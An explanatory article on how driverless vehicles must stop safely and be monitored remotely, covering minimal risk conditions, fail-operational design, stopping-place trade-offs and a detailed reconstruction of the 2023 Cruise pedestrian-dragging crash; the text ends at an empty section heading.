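# Emergency Stopping and Remote Monitoring Requirements for Driverless Vehicles

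## Why a vehicle without a driver must be able to stop itself and call for help

A driverless vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle that travels on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Waymo already runs commercial driverless taxis in American cities, Baidu does the same in China, and Aurora hauls freight in the United States. The rules for these vehicles commonly require them to bring themselves to a safe stop when they can no longer drive safely. In many places, people at a distance must also be able to watch the vehicle, help it or shut it down.

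Both requirements replace work that a driver used to do. If a brake starts to stick on a motorway, the driver feels the car pull to one side, slows down, looks for a shoulder or an exit, switches on the hazard lights, perhaps sets out a reflective triangle, and phones a breakdown service. Without a driver, software has to detect the fault, choose a stopping place and steer there. Lamps have to warn other traffic without anyone stepping out. The vehicle has to call for help over a radio link, and someone has to be there to answer.

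American trucking law shows how awkward it can be to hand a driver's duties to a vehicle. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates interstate trucking, and its *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) restates the rule that the driver of a truck stopped on a highway or its shoulder must switch on the hazard flashers and put out warning devices within ten minutes. One triangle goes about 10 feet from the truck, one about 100 feet behind it and one about 100 feet ahead. A driverless truck has nobody to place them, so Aurora asked in 2023 to use flashing amber lamps on the cab instead. According to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026), the agency refused in December 2024, Aurora sued, and a five-year exemption took effect on 7 October 2026. The lamps must light within five minutes of the stop and have a redundant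 power source, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los triángulos de advertencia* (2026).

The evidence behind that decision was fairly limited. In a trial, 34 Aurora trucks covered more than 500,000 miles, but the lamps were lit for less than ten hours in total, during which they worked without a fault. An association of independent truckers objected that a lamp on the cab is useless if the truck lies on its side or the lamp fails. FMCSA replied that triangles fall over too, and that it had no data suggesting lamps fail more often.

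### The basic terms

Most discussion of driverless vehicles uses terms from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually called J3016. An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together do all of the driving while switched on, which means steering, braking, accelerating, monitoring the road and responding to what happens there, but not choosing the destination. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

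When the ADS fails or leaves its ODD, either a person takes over or the system brings the vehicle to a stop. This response is called fallback. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system requests it, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds to give them time. At Level 4, the system must cope without a person, as long as the vehicle started inside its ODD. A Level 3 car may be able to park itself on a clear shoulder, but Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) that this is not enough for Level 4, because the same car might fail on a bridge with no shoulder, and a Level 3 system is not guaranteed to handle that case.

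In one of the standard's examples, a tire bursts on a Level 3 car, and the person in the driver's seat feels the car lurch, takes the wheel, turns on the hazard lamps and steers to the shoulder. In another, a Level 4 vehicle develops a serious fault in a city center, and the vehicle itself turns on the hazard lamps, moves to the shoulder, parks and automatically calls for help.

The stopped state is called the minimal risk condition (MRC), and the driving that takes the vehicle there is the minimal risk maneuver (MRM). SAE defines the MRC as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, lists a mechanical breakdown, an ADS failure, departure from the ODD, and a person not responding to a request to take over as typical causes. "Minimal" means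 lower than the alternatives available at that moment. Neither definition sets a maximum level of risk, which is one reason specialists still dispute whether a stop in a live traffic lane should count as an MRC.

### Watching, advising and steering from a distance

Three kinds of remote work are easy to confuse, and this example shows how they differ. A double-parked van blocks a driverless car's lane, and the car can get past only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane.

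With remote monitoring, a person in a control room sees that the car has been standing still for several minutes. That person can alert a colleague or send someone to the street, but doesn't give the car instructions.

With remote assistance, the car sends a request. A person looks through its cameras and sends back permission to cross the line or a suggested path around the van. The ADS does all the steering and braking and remains responsible for avoiding oncoming traffic.

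With remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes the car over a wireless link, perhaps with a joystick.

The last two cases might look the same to a bystander, but Wendling classes a car that needs a remote driver to get past the van as Level 3 and one that needs only advice as Level 4. A Level 4 vehicle may still have a remote driver at times. J3016 includes the example of a campus delivery vehicle that parks itself after a fault and then returns to its yard under remote control. The remote driver is a convenience in that case, because the vehicle has already parked without help.

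BSI (2023) excludes driving, fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. Similarly, under AVSC (2023), guidance from an industry consortium, a vehicle reaches an MRC when conditions exceed its design and can then request help. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argued in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent requests for assistance may cost a company money but are not a sign of danger. He saw the danger in a vehicle that misreads its surroundings and drives on without requesting help. His point holds well for a car that has stopped somewhere harmless, but waiting for help in a bad location adds risk.

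### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A driverless car cannot safely respond to a broken part by switching itself off, as an electric drill can. At 100 kilometers per hour, it covers about 28 meters every second, and if its computer shuts down, it keeps rolling with nothing steering it. In an ordinary car, the driver can take over. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that the designers of a Level 4 vehicle cannot count on a driver as a last layer of protection.

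Their paper gives exact definitions for terms that engineers had been using loosely. A safe state is one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. Each combination of faults, *f*, then gets a score *o(f)*:

- *o(f)* = 1 if the system stays in a safe state and still does its job;
- *o(f)* = 0 if it stays in a safe state but no longer does its job;
- *o(f)* = −1 otherwise.

A score of 0 means that the system is fail-safe for that combination of faults, and −1 means that it is fail-unsafe. A score of 1 means that the system is either fail-operational, still performing at least as well as its specification requires, or fail-degraded, performing less well but safely, like a car engine that limits itself to low speed after a fault. Many engineers call both cases "fail-operational", meaning that enough of the system still works to reach a good place to stop. This looser sense is adequate for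 a car heading to the shoulder, because the car can get there slowly.

Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steering system in which two electric motors, A and B, turn the same rack. When motor A develops a fault, a safeguard cuts its torque to zero so that it cannot oppose B. Motor A by itself has failed safe, but the steering now depends on B, because nothing else can turn the wheels. If B can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering is fail-operational. If B supplies less, but enough to drive carefully, the steering is fail-degraded.

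A driverless car that pulls over and parks after a fault is fail-safe, because it stops driving and settles into a defined state. But its parts must keep working for seconds or minutes after the fault to get it there, so they need backups. Without them, a brake failure may leave the car unable to stop, and it cannot reach the shoulder if the steering fails. The computers need a backup because something has to plan the maneuver, and the power supply needs one because the brakes, steering, computers, lamps and radio may all draw on it. J3016's examples of Level 4 fallback include switching to backup power and to a second computing module.

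Sensors belong on the list too. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society in 2022, imagined a car that loses critical sensors when it hits a deer. Its wheels and brakes still work, but it can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so it stops where it is. A human driver blinded in the same collision might do that too, but Smith argues that engineers can give the car more sensors, while they can't redesign the human.

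Backup parts cannot protect a vehicle against every failure. Stolte and colleagues note that car makers regularly assume that only one fault occurs at a time, and that a single combination of faults the designers did not cover is enough to make a label like "fail-operational" untrue of the whole system. Identical backups can also fail together. Kröger and Brettin (2026), *Automated vehicles*, cite nuclear power plants, which could not reach very low failure rates just by adding more emergency generators and needed generators of different designs.

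### The safety argument

The requirement to stop and the requirement for remote support belong to one argument, with four premises.

1. The vehicle detects that it should not continue.
2. It still has enough working parts to reach a stopping place.
3. Being stopped there is less risky than going on.
4. Someone learns of the stop and resolves it in good time.

If all four hold, no failure leaves people at unreasonable risk. German, European, UN and Californian rules make parts of this legal duties in different ways.

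Detection is the hardest to establish in advance. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk maneuver and sorted them into failures within the ODD, arrival at the limits of the ODD, and events that nobody considered at the design stage. A dead power supply is easy to detect, but the software may have no test for an event that nobody considered. With a small group of experts, the two researchers then traced what could follow from five of the reasons, using a tree of yes-or-no questions for each. In most cases the vehicle could start its maneuver and reach a stop, but in some it would have kept driving in conditions that broke traffic rules or fell outside its design. Because this was a brainstorming exercise, it does not measure how often that would happen, but it led Kröger and Brettin to ask whether vehicles need continuous monitoring from outside.

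The premise about a working set of parts rests on the backups already described. The third premise is only a comparison, which leaves a gap in the argument, because a stop can be less risky than going on and still be too risky. Stopping in a motorway lane, with traffic approaching at high speed, may be an example. Stolte and colleagues likewise note that the risk of a minimal risk condition (MRC) may exceed the accepted level, in which case the MRC is not a safe state. Kröger and Brettin conclude that a vehicle should perhaps not drive in an area where it could only make an unacceptable stop, even if it drives there perfectly well when nothing is broken.

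Otherwise, as the fourth premise requires, the dangerous stop has to be kept short. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) call for a hierarchy of stopped conditions in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*. As Kröger and Brettin summarize their view, whether a stop is acceptable depends on how often such stops happen, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves them. A poor position may be tolerable for two minutes but not for an hour.

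Resolving a stop is also difficult. The person monitoring remotely has to work out why the vehicle stopped, check the situation inside and around it, and choose whether to leave it there, send it back into traffic or move it slowly to a better spot. Moving it can make things worse if the radio link drops partway or the damaged vehicle swerves into a faster lane. Kröger and Brettin found that regulations in the EU, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, along with the main safety standards, do not specify this stage in detail.

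All four premises must hold in the same incident. If each held in 99 failures out of 100, at least one could still be false in as many as four failures out of 100. A single cause can also make several premises false at once. A power failure may disable both the steering and the radio link, and a fault shared by a whole fleet may strand more cars than a shoulder has room for.

### What the argument does not promise

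Being able to stop and call for help would not prevent every crash. Stolte and colleagues define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, following ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic systems. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and some risk always remains even when it is below the accepted threshold. The case for these abilities also concerns only vehicles that can no longer drive safely, so it does not cover a fully working automated driving system that misjudges a gap in traffic.

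ISO 26262 defines "harm" as injury to people, so a blocked street counts toward risk only if somebody gets hurt. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of stops that caused trouble without a collision. In Austin, Texas, a robotaxi reportedly stalled near a mass shooting, in the path of an ambulance, until emergency workers moved it by hand. The shooting killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. The car hit nobody, so a safety record that counted only collisions would omit the incident.

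The argument also does not assume constant human control. Under J3016, remote assistance begins with an event, such as a request from the vehicle, and the ADS keeps driving throughout. One person may look after several vehicles. All four premises can be true of a taxi that completes a whole day of trips without anyone intervening.

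## What counts as a safe stop

The safety argument for driverless vehicles depends on a stopped vehicle posing less risk than one that drives on, and the risk depends largely on where the vehicle stops. Engineers disagree about whether a car stopped on a wide shoulder and a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway have both reached a minimal risk condition (MRC).

SAE International's *J3016* (2021) requires only a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition does not specify where the vehicle may stop or for how long. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), a European taxonomy, has nearly the same definition, but its explanation widens the purpose to avoiding a collision "or other loss", which could include a blocked ambulance.

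### A stop in a moving lane

Read literally, J3016 allows a car stopped in a lane of moving traffic to count as having reached an MRC. Under a note on Levels 4 and 5, the outcome depends on the type and extent of the failure, the operational design domain (ODD) of the automated driving system (ADS) and the conditions at the time. The vehicle may stop in its current travel path, leave the active lanes or even drive itself back to its depot.

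Other passages in J3016 make sense only if a lane stop does not count as an MRC. According to SAE International, a Level 3 car with no shoulder beside it may be unable to reach an MRC by itself, though it could presumably still brake in its lane. Another passage treats the two as alternatives. When a passenger pulls an emergency lever, the ADS either achieves an MRC, for instance because a shoulder is available, or stops in its path.

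J3016 uses a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for some lane stops. This is a vehicle function, outside the ADS, that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop wherever it is. It applies when a failure has disabled the ADS completely, for example because the backup power also ran out, or when the person in a Level 3 car has ignored a request to take over for a long time. If the ADS stops one driverless car and a simpler backup stops another, only the first is in an MRC, even though both could be standing in the same lane with the same lamps flashing, presenting the same obstacle to a driver coming up behind.

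Tandon and colleagues point out that the concept also assumes less motion means less risk. That is reasonable for a car that can no longer steer, but much less so for one stopped on a road where traffic is moving at 100 kilometers per hour.

An industry group tried to work out when a lane stop is legitimate. In the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), its members point out that SAE's definition has no acceptance criteria, meaning no test of whether a given stop is good enough in a given situation. They prefer what they call "park vehicle", where the vehicle leaves the driving lane first, but they accept "stop-in-path" as a valid MRC in several cases:

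- stop-and-go traffic keeps the vehicle from reaching the side of the road before its reserve battery runs down;
- an axle breaks, or an actuator fails to carry out its command even after the countermeasures have run;
- several redundant sensors contradict one another;
- the vehicle has been in a collision and is too damaged to move;
- a whiteout begins, or an obstruction blocks both the road and the shoulder.

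The consortium also wanted vehicles to keep enough sensing, steering and braking ability to make a controlled stop throughout a trip, including while they are trying to reach a better place to stop. Once stopped, a vehicle should stay in place without relying on its own power, which helps define "stable". A stop that a passenger triggers with an emergency button is not an MRC in the consortium's scheme, because no fallback has taken place, but the 2021 text of J3016 allows such a stop to end in one. The consortium did not settle the hardest question, when a vehicle should give up trying to park and stop in its lane instead, and asked standards developers to write criteria for it.

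The April 2021 edition of SAE J3016 is still current, but a revision is under way. ISO, which publishes a technically equivalent text jointly with SAE International, marked that text "to be revised" in June 2023, and the German standards body DIN dates the start of their joint project to August 2023. The industry consortium AVSC has published its own vocabulary, SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025), which classifies the ways a driverless vehicle can be stationary. The 2026 UN rules call a safe stop a "mitigated" risk condition, and a drafting paper summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows its end state to vary with the situation.

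### The attainable stop and the expected stop

In his Stanford Center for Internet and Society essay, Bryant Walker Smith proposed resolving the ambiguity by splitting the MRC into two terms.

The attainable MRC is the best state that the vehicle can reach now, given the limits of the ADS, the rest of the vehicle and the driving environment. The expected MRC is the state that it should reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the environment, as if the ADS had none. Smith thinks that J3016's definition describes the attainable MRC, while most people who use the term, including SAE in parts of J3016, mean the expected one.

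He works through three examples, each with a Level 4 system. In one, the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic. The motor can no longer turn the wheels, so the car may be unable to reach the shoulder. Even with software that works perfectly, the car could do no better than brake in its lane, turn on its hazard lights and call for help. The attainable and expected conditions are the same, so the ADS has performed as it should, even though the car is stopped in traffic.

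In another case, a blizzard or a crash suddenly blocks a narrow road for every vehicle on it. The car is working properly but may have no safe way to reach the side. Stopping in the lane is again both achievable and expected.

In the remaining example, the deer strike from the previous section, the car has lost critical sensors, so a stop in its lane may be the attainable condition. But a working ADS would have stopped on the shoulder, so that is the expected condition, and the ADS has failed to reach it.

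Smith insists on calling this a failure, but he doesn't think it necessarily makes the system unacceptable. Engineers who design for safety assume that parts will sometimes fail, and a rare failure may be acceptable.

The distinction matters most for badly designed systems. Suppose a car lacks adequate backup power and stops in its lane when the main supply fails. On the attainable reading, it has reached its MRC because it could do nothing else. On the expected reading, it has fallen short because poor design does not lower the standard. Smith and the industry consortium agree about mechanical breakdowns and blocked roads. But the consortium accepts a lane stop as a valid MRC when the sensors contradict one another, and Smith would probably count that as a failure of the ADS.

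### Why the definition of Level 4 becomes circular

Smith's stronger criticism is that J3016's wording makes the definition of Level 4 circular. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC) without a person's help. If an MRC is whatever state the system can reach given its present design and condition, then any system that stops has reached one.

Suppose a motorway feature is designed without the ability to pull over. Whenever the person in the driver's seat fails to respond to a request to take over, the car brakes to a stop in its lane. If a system's minimal risk condition (MRC) is the best stop it can achieve, then stopping in the lane is this feature's MRC, and the feature is Level 4 because it reaches that MRC reliably. Yet the classic example of a Level 3 system also stops the car when the person fails to respond, but does not consistently reach the shoulder.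 Smith concludes that, on this reading, Level 3 ceases to exist.

J3016 contains a partial answer. When a Level 3 car stops in its lane with an unresponsive person, J3016 classes the stop as failure mitigation rather than an MRC, so the stop does not make the car Level 4. This reasoning is circular, because the stop is classed as failure mitigation on the grounds that the feature is Level 3, and the feature is Level 3 because its stop is not an MRC. It therefore doesn't help anyone decide which level to assign. Testing could not settle the level either, because according to SAE International, a level expresses the manufacturer's design intention, which no complete set of tests could verify.

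The expected condition avoids a circular definition by setting the required stop independently of the system. The vehicle has to stop outside the active travel lanes unless the road, or some part of the vehicle other than the ADS, prevents it. The person has to achieve this at Level 3, and the ADS has to at Level 4. A company that calls its feature Level 4 is therefore promising that the ADS will meet this requirement.

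The effect of this circularity depends on who uses the definition. SAE states that J3016 imposes no requirements, so a company that stops its cars in traffic does not violate it. But if a legislator copies "achieve a minimal risk condition" into a law without specifying where the vehicle must stop, the law may require little more than the ability to stop.

Smith admits that his proposal has a big disadvantage because the line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. He asks whether a brake actuator, the device that applies the brakes on command, is part of the ADS, and whether it matters that an ordinary car would have the same one. The line is even less clear in a vehicle designed from the start to drive itself, with closely integrated systems. SAE International also acknowledges that an ADS may share processors and operating code with other vehicle systems.

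Whether a failed part belongs to the vehicle or to the ADS could change how a real stop is judged. If a jammed actuator belongs to the vehicle, a stop in the lane may be the expected condition, and the ADS has succeeded. If it belongs to the ADS, the same stop is a failure. The manufacturer knows the design best and would usually prefer to assign the actuator to the vehicle. The consortium's example of a reserve battery running down in stop-and-go traffic is also hard to classify. One engineer could blame the traffic, which is part of the environment, and another could say that the battery was too small.

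Smith replies that J3016 already distinguishes the ADS from the vehicle, since it assigns failure mitigation to the vehicle, not the ADS. He also likes the picture of the ADS as a driver, separate from the car it drives. The reply is fair, but J3016 uses the distinction only to classify terms. Smith would use it to decide whether a system had failed, which would give manufacturers much more reason to argue about where the boundary lies.

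### Ranking the places to stop

Even the expected condition treats everything outside the travel lanes alike, though a narrow shoulder beside fast traffic is a much worse place to stop than a parking lot. Smith therefore also proposed ranking stopping places, from worst to best: an active lane, a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder, a parking lot, and the front of a hospital emergency department. The last makes sense if a passenger has collapsed, so the best place depends partly on why the vehicle is stopping. *Enabling safe adoption of automated vehicles through best practice*, from the British standards body BSI, draws on consultations with the industry and similarly calls for considering what triggered the stop when choosing the response with the lowest overall risk. It also finds that current standards do not cover the variety of situations that vehicles meet on the road.

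*Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1), published in July 2024, classifies minimal risk maneuvers (MRMs) by type and gives basic principles for deciding which type a vehicle can perform in a given situation (ISO, 2024). Its detailed requirements and test procedures cover only the two simplest types, a straight stop and an in-lane stop, which are at the bottom of the ranking. Kröger and Brettin describe a draft Part 2 that sets minimum requirements and tests for a stop on the road shoulder, from the start of the maneuver to its end. Smith would normally expect a vehicle to make this kind of stop.

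A ranking also holds for only one kind of road. Kröger and Brettin compare lane stops and shoulder stops on motorways and on urban or rural roads. Stopping in the lane on a motorway is usually not considered safe because the surrounding traffic is moving so much faster than the stationary car. The speed difference is smaller on city streets, and drivers there are more used to finding a stopped vehicle in the road. The hard shoulder usually involves the least risk, but they note that it may not stay safe if traffic conditions change. The risk levels in their comparison are illustrative rather than measured, and they warn that real data could change the order.

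Moving to a safer stopping place can itself cause a crash, for example if the car crosses two lanes with a damaged steering motor. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a vehicle that maneuvers without analyzing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk maneuver (MRM), even though the maneuver, like any other, might end in a minimal risk condition (MRC). Flaherty, in *Removing risk from AV manoeuvres*, describes BSI guidance under which the designer weighs the risk of the maneuver together with the risk of the place where it ends. His example is a core system failure on a motorway, where the car could either pull over and stop or continue at a lower speed.

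### How often, how risky and how long

The criterion that Kröger and Brettin report covers where a vehicle stops, how often it stops and how quickly someone resolves the stop. They credit it to *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, which Magnus Gyllenhammar and five co-authors presented at a 2021 workshop on safety-critical automotive systems. That paper concerns the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. A company can limit this argument to the system's operational design domain (ODD) only if the vehicle has a way of staying inside the ODD, and the minimal risk condition (MRC) is part of how it does so. The paper calls for a hierarchy of MRCs because a vehicle can lose different abilities at different times.

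A simple formula can express the criterion, with the risk of the maneuver added:

harm per driving hour = *f* × (*m* + *s* × *T*)

Here *f* is the number of stops per driving hour, *m* is the risk of the maneuver itself, *s* is the risk per hour of standing in that place, and *T* is the number of hours until someone clears the stop. "Harm" can mean the expected number of crashes that injure someone.

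These numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose a vehicle stops once every 1,000 driving hours (*f* = 0.001). Braking in the lane is an easy maneuver (*m* = 0.00001), but standing there is dangerous (*s* = 0.01). Reaching the shoulder is ten times riskier (*m* = 0.0001), but standing there is a hundred times safer (*s* = 0.0001).

If clearing the stop takes half an hour, the lane gives 0.001 × (0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.00000501, and the shoulder gives 0.001 × (0.0001 + 0.0001 × 0.5) = 0.00000015. Per billion driving hours, that is 5,010 for the lane and 150 for the shoulder.

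| Time until cleared | Lane: injury crashes per billion hours | Shoulder: injury crashes per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours (30 minutes) | 5,010 | 150 |
| 0.01 hours (36 seconds) | 110 | 101 |

With a half-hour wait, stopping in the lane is about 33 times worse than stopping on the shoulder, and nearly all of the lane's harm comes from the time the car stands there. When someone clears the stop in 36 seconds, the shoulder's advantage shrinks to about 8 percent, because most of its harm comes from the maneuver to reach it, which a quick response cannot reduce. The two are equally harmful at just under 33 seconds, and for shorter waits in this example, the car would do better to stay in its lane.

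A fast remote team might make some lane stops acceptable, but not all, because the time to clear a stop depends on its cause. A car that has halted because it can't interpret a traffic cone may need only a quick answer from a remote assistant. A car with a broken axle needs a tow truck, and no remote assistant can clear it in 36 seconds. Problems that physically prevent a car from reaching the shoulder also tend to take longer to clear.

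A company that reports only its median response time can also hide the danger of rare long stops. Suppose that 99 stops out of 100 last 36 seconds and one lasts five hours. The median is still 36 seconds, but the mean is about 0.06 hours, or three and a half minutes. With the same invented risks, stopping in the lane now causes 609 injury crashes per billion hours and stopping on the shoulder causes 106, so one long stop in every hundred makes the lane nearly six times as dangerous as the shoulder.

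Harm is proportional to the number of stops, so halving the stops halves the harm, wherever the vehicle stops. In the half-hour case, a system that always stopped in its lane would have to stop about 1/33 as often as one that always reached the shoulder to cause the same harm.

The formula leaves out the risk of moving off again, which is a problem for whoever decides how a vehicle leaves its stop. It also treats the standing risk as constant, although fog or the evening rush could raise it while the vehicle waits. Most importantly, it compares options without setting a limit on risk. Kröger and Brettin repeatedly mention an accepted risk threshold but expressly leave it undefined, so a regulator adopting the criterion would still have to choose a number.

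### A truck on the highway shoulder

A driverless truck that has pulled onto a highway shoulder has usually done what Smith would expect. The U.S. federal rule described earlier would also require a driver to set out warning triangles by hand, including one about 100 feet behind the truck.

In the formula, the triangles reduce *s*, the risk of standing there. They add only a little warning time, since a car traveling at 100 kilometers per hour covers 100 feet in about 1.1 seconds. But if a truck breaks down just beyond a bend or a crest, approaching drivers may not see it until they are close, and a triangle farther back can alert them sooner.

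Aurora's exemption, in force since October 2026, lets flashing lamps on the cab replace the warning triangles. The lamps move with the truck and expose nobody to traffic. Unlike triangles, they need electricity for as long as the truck is stopped, and a power failure may be why it stopped. So the redundant power source that the exemption requires has to keep the lamps flashing after the maneuver ends. J3016 includes warning lamps in its examples of fallback but not in its definition of an MRC, so a truck standing unlit on the shoulder at night could still meet that definition.

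## The Cruise crash in San Francisco, October 2023

Designers often program driverless cars to pull out of traffic after a problem. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi stopped, then followed such a rule and began to pull over with a woman trapped underneath it.

The taxi belonged to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM) and had run driverless taxis in the city since September 2021. Most of the public evidence comes from a document Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise hired both firms and blacked out large parts of the technical analysis. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, complains that the company hid even the number of cameras on the car. Exponent's timings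 and speeds come from the car's recorded data and video, so they are more reliable than its judgments about what a reasonable driver could have done.

### The crash second by second

At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street, with the Cruise car in the right lane. When the light turned green, both drove across the intersection toward a crosswalk on the far side. A woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

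| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −4.7 | She pauses in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph; the Cruise car is traveling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software sends braking and steering commands at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
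| +0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| +5.8 | The software registers a wheel problem and orders a stop |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet from its first stop |

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car may not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian. Because the brakes take time to respond, to avoid her the software would have had to send a braking command at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in the lane. Human drivers take about 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, and would then have needed more than a second to stop.

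Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, judges the software more harshly. He argues that the car could physically have stopped in time, and that even braking somewhat later could have made the impact less severe. He also points out that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not take this into account in its planning.

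San Francisco police found the Nissan driver most at fault. Smith objects to the summary "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" because it leaves out the hit-and-run driver. But the dragging was a separate event, and all of its causes lay in the Cruise car.

### How the software chose between staying and pulling over

Cruise's collision detection subsystem had to recognize a collision and then select a response. Sometimes the car would stay where it had stopped, which Exponent calls an emergency stop. In many other cases it would pull over out of traffic, which is called an "outermost lane stop". According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on factors such as who or what was involved, which part of the car took the impact and how severe the collision appeared.

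The software's classification of the woman became intermittent after the Nissan hit her, and it last correctly identified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car struck her. The classification was still good enough because the subsystem had only two categories, one for motor vehicles and other large objects and one for small objects and vulnerable road users, meaning people outside vehicles. It put anything unidentified in the second category and treated it like a pedestrian.

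The subsystem misidentified the point of impact. It used the position that the software's tracking had given the woman just before the collision. At that moment, the car's lidars, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent outward toward the next lane. The subsystem therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her. Cruise's rules treated this as a less severe collision, so the software chose to pull over.

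The software also misjudged the car's location. The car was already in the outermost lane, with only a bike lane to its right, so it met the requirement for an outermost lane stop. But Cruise's digital map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and drove the car on to find another.

According to Exponent, the root cause of the dragging was that the car misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the map error was a contributing factor. Exponent concludes that avoiding either error would probably have kept the car still. If the car had classified the impact as frontal, it would have made an emergency stop, and a correct map would have shown that it was already in an acceptable place to stop.

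The car's sensors picked up signs that someone was under it. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest, but the software detected the legs only briefly and didn't classify or track them. Her body also resisted the car's motion, which made the wheels turn at different rates. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software wrongly attributed this to a failed wheel speed sensor, and the car stopped as a result. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over.

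### Where the safety argument broke

The car could still steer, brake and reach a stopping place, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash. So the second premise of the safety argument, that the vehicle has enough working parts, was true.

The first premise is that the vehicle detects that it should not continue. The car detected a collision and braked to a stop in less than two seconds, but it failed to detect that it had to stay stopped, and it moved again after one twentieth of a second. Engineers usually apply this premise to a moving vehicle with a fault, whereas this car was stationary and had no fault, and the danger was underneath it. The crash fits well into Kröger and Brettin's category of events that nobody considered at the design stage. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, called it an "edge case". Koopman replies that calling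 it that does nothing to prevent the next one, and that a driverless car has to respond reasonably to dangerous events that other people start.

The third premise compares the risk of staying stopped with the risk of driving on. With a person under the car, staying stopped was clearly safer, so the premise was true of the first stop. The software moved the car because it had incorrect information.

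The rule itself made this mistake possible. In the formula from the previous section, pulling over is usually worthwhile because the risk of the maneuver, *m*, is small. With someone trapped under the car, however, the maneuver is almost certain to injure them, so *m* is large, and no parking place is safe enough to make up for that. A ranking of stopping places leaves out the risk of reaching them.

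### What the remote staff knew

Cruise's remote assistance staff were contractors in Arizona. They didn't watch each car continuously, and the software could move a car after a collision without their permission.

Within seconds of the impact, the car sent remote staff in Arizona a three-second video. Koopman combined the timelines in the two reports and estimates that the staff had a live connection within five seconds, while the car was still dragging the woman. According to a message from Cruise's chief operating officer, as transcribed by Luu, the car moved before they connected. On either account, nobody in Arizona could have prevented the car from moving, because it started 1.83 seconds after the impact. Someone who connected at five seconds would have had less than four seconds to understand the video and halt the car before it stopped by itself.

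According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one operator saw the woman "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm either account because one operator declined an interview and the other never replied.

Quinn Emanuel also says that the car pulled over because remote staff had characterized the crash as a minor collision. The timing makes that very unlikely. In Luu's transcription, the employee notes behind this statement read only "Detected as a minor collision", which fits an automatic classification by the software much better.

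The remote link was useful once the car had stopped. Emergency workers spoke to the remote staff through the car and told them several times to keep it parked, then freed the woman with heavy rescue tools. But Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise had called the emergency services; a bystander called about two minutes after the crash. The remote staff's information also spread slowly within Cruise. Its crisis team got its first clear written account of the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, from an engineer who had looked through the remote assistance data.

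### What Cruise told regulators

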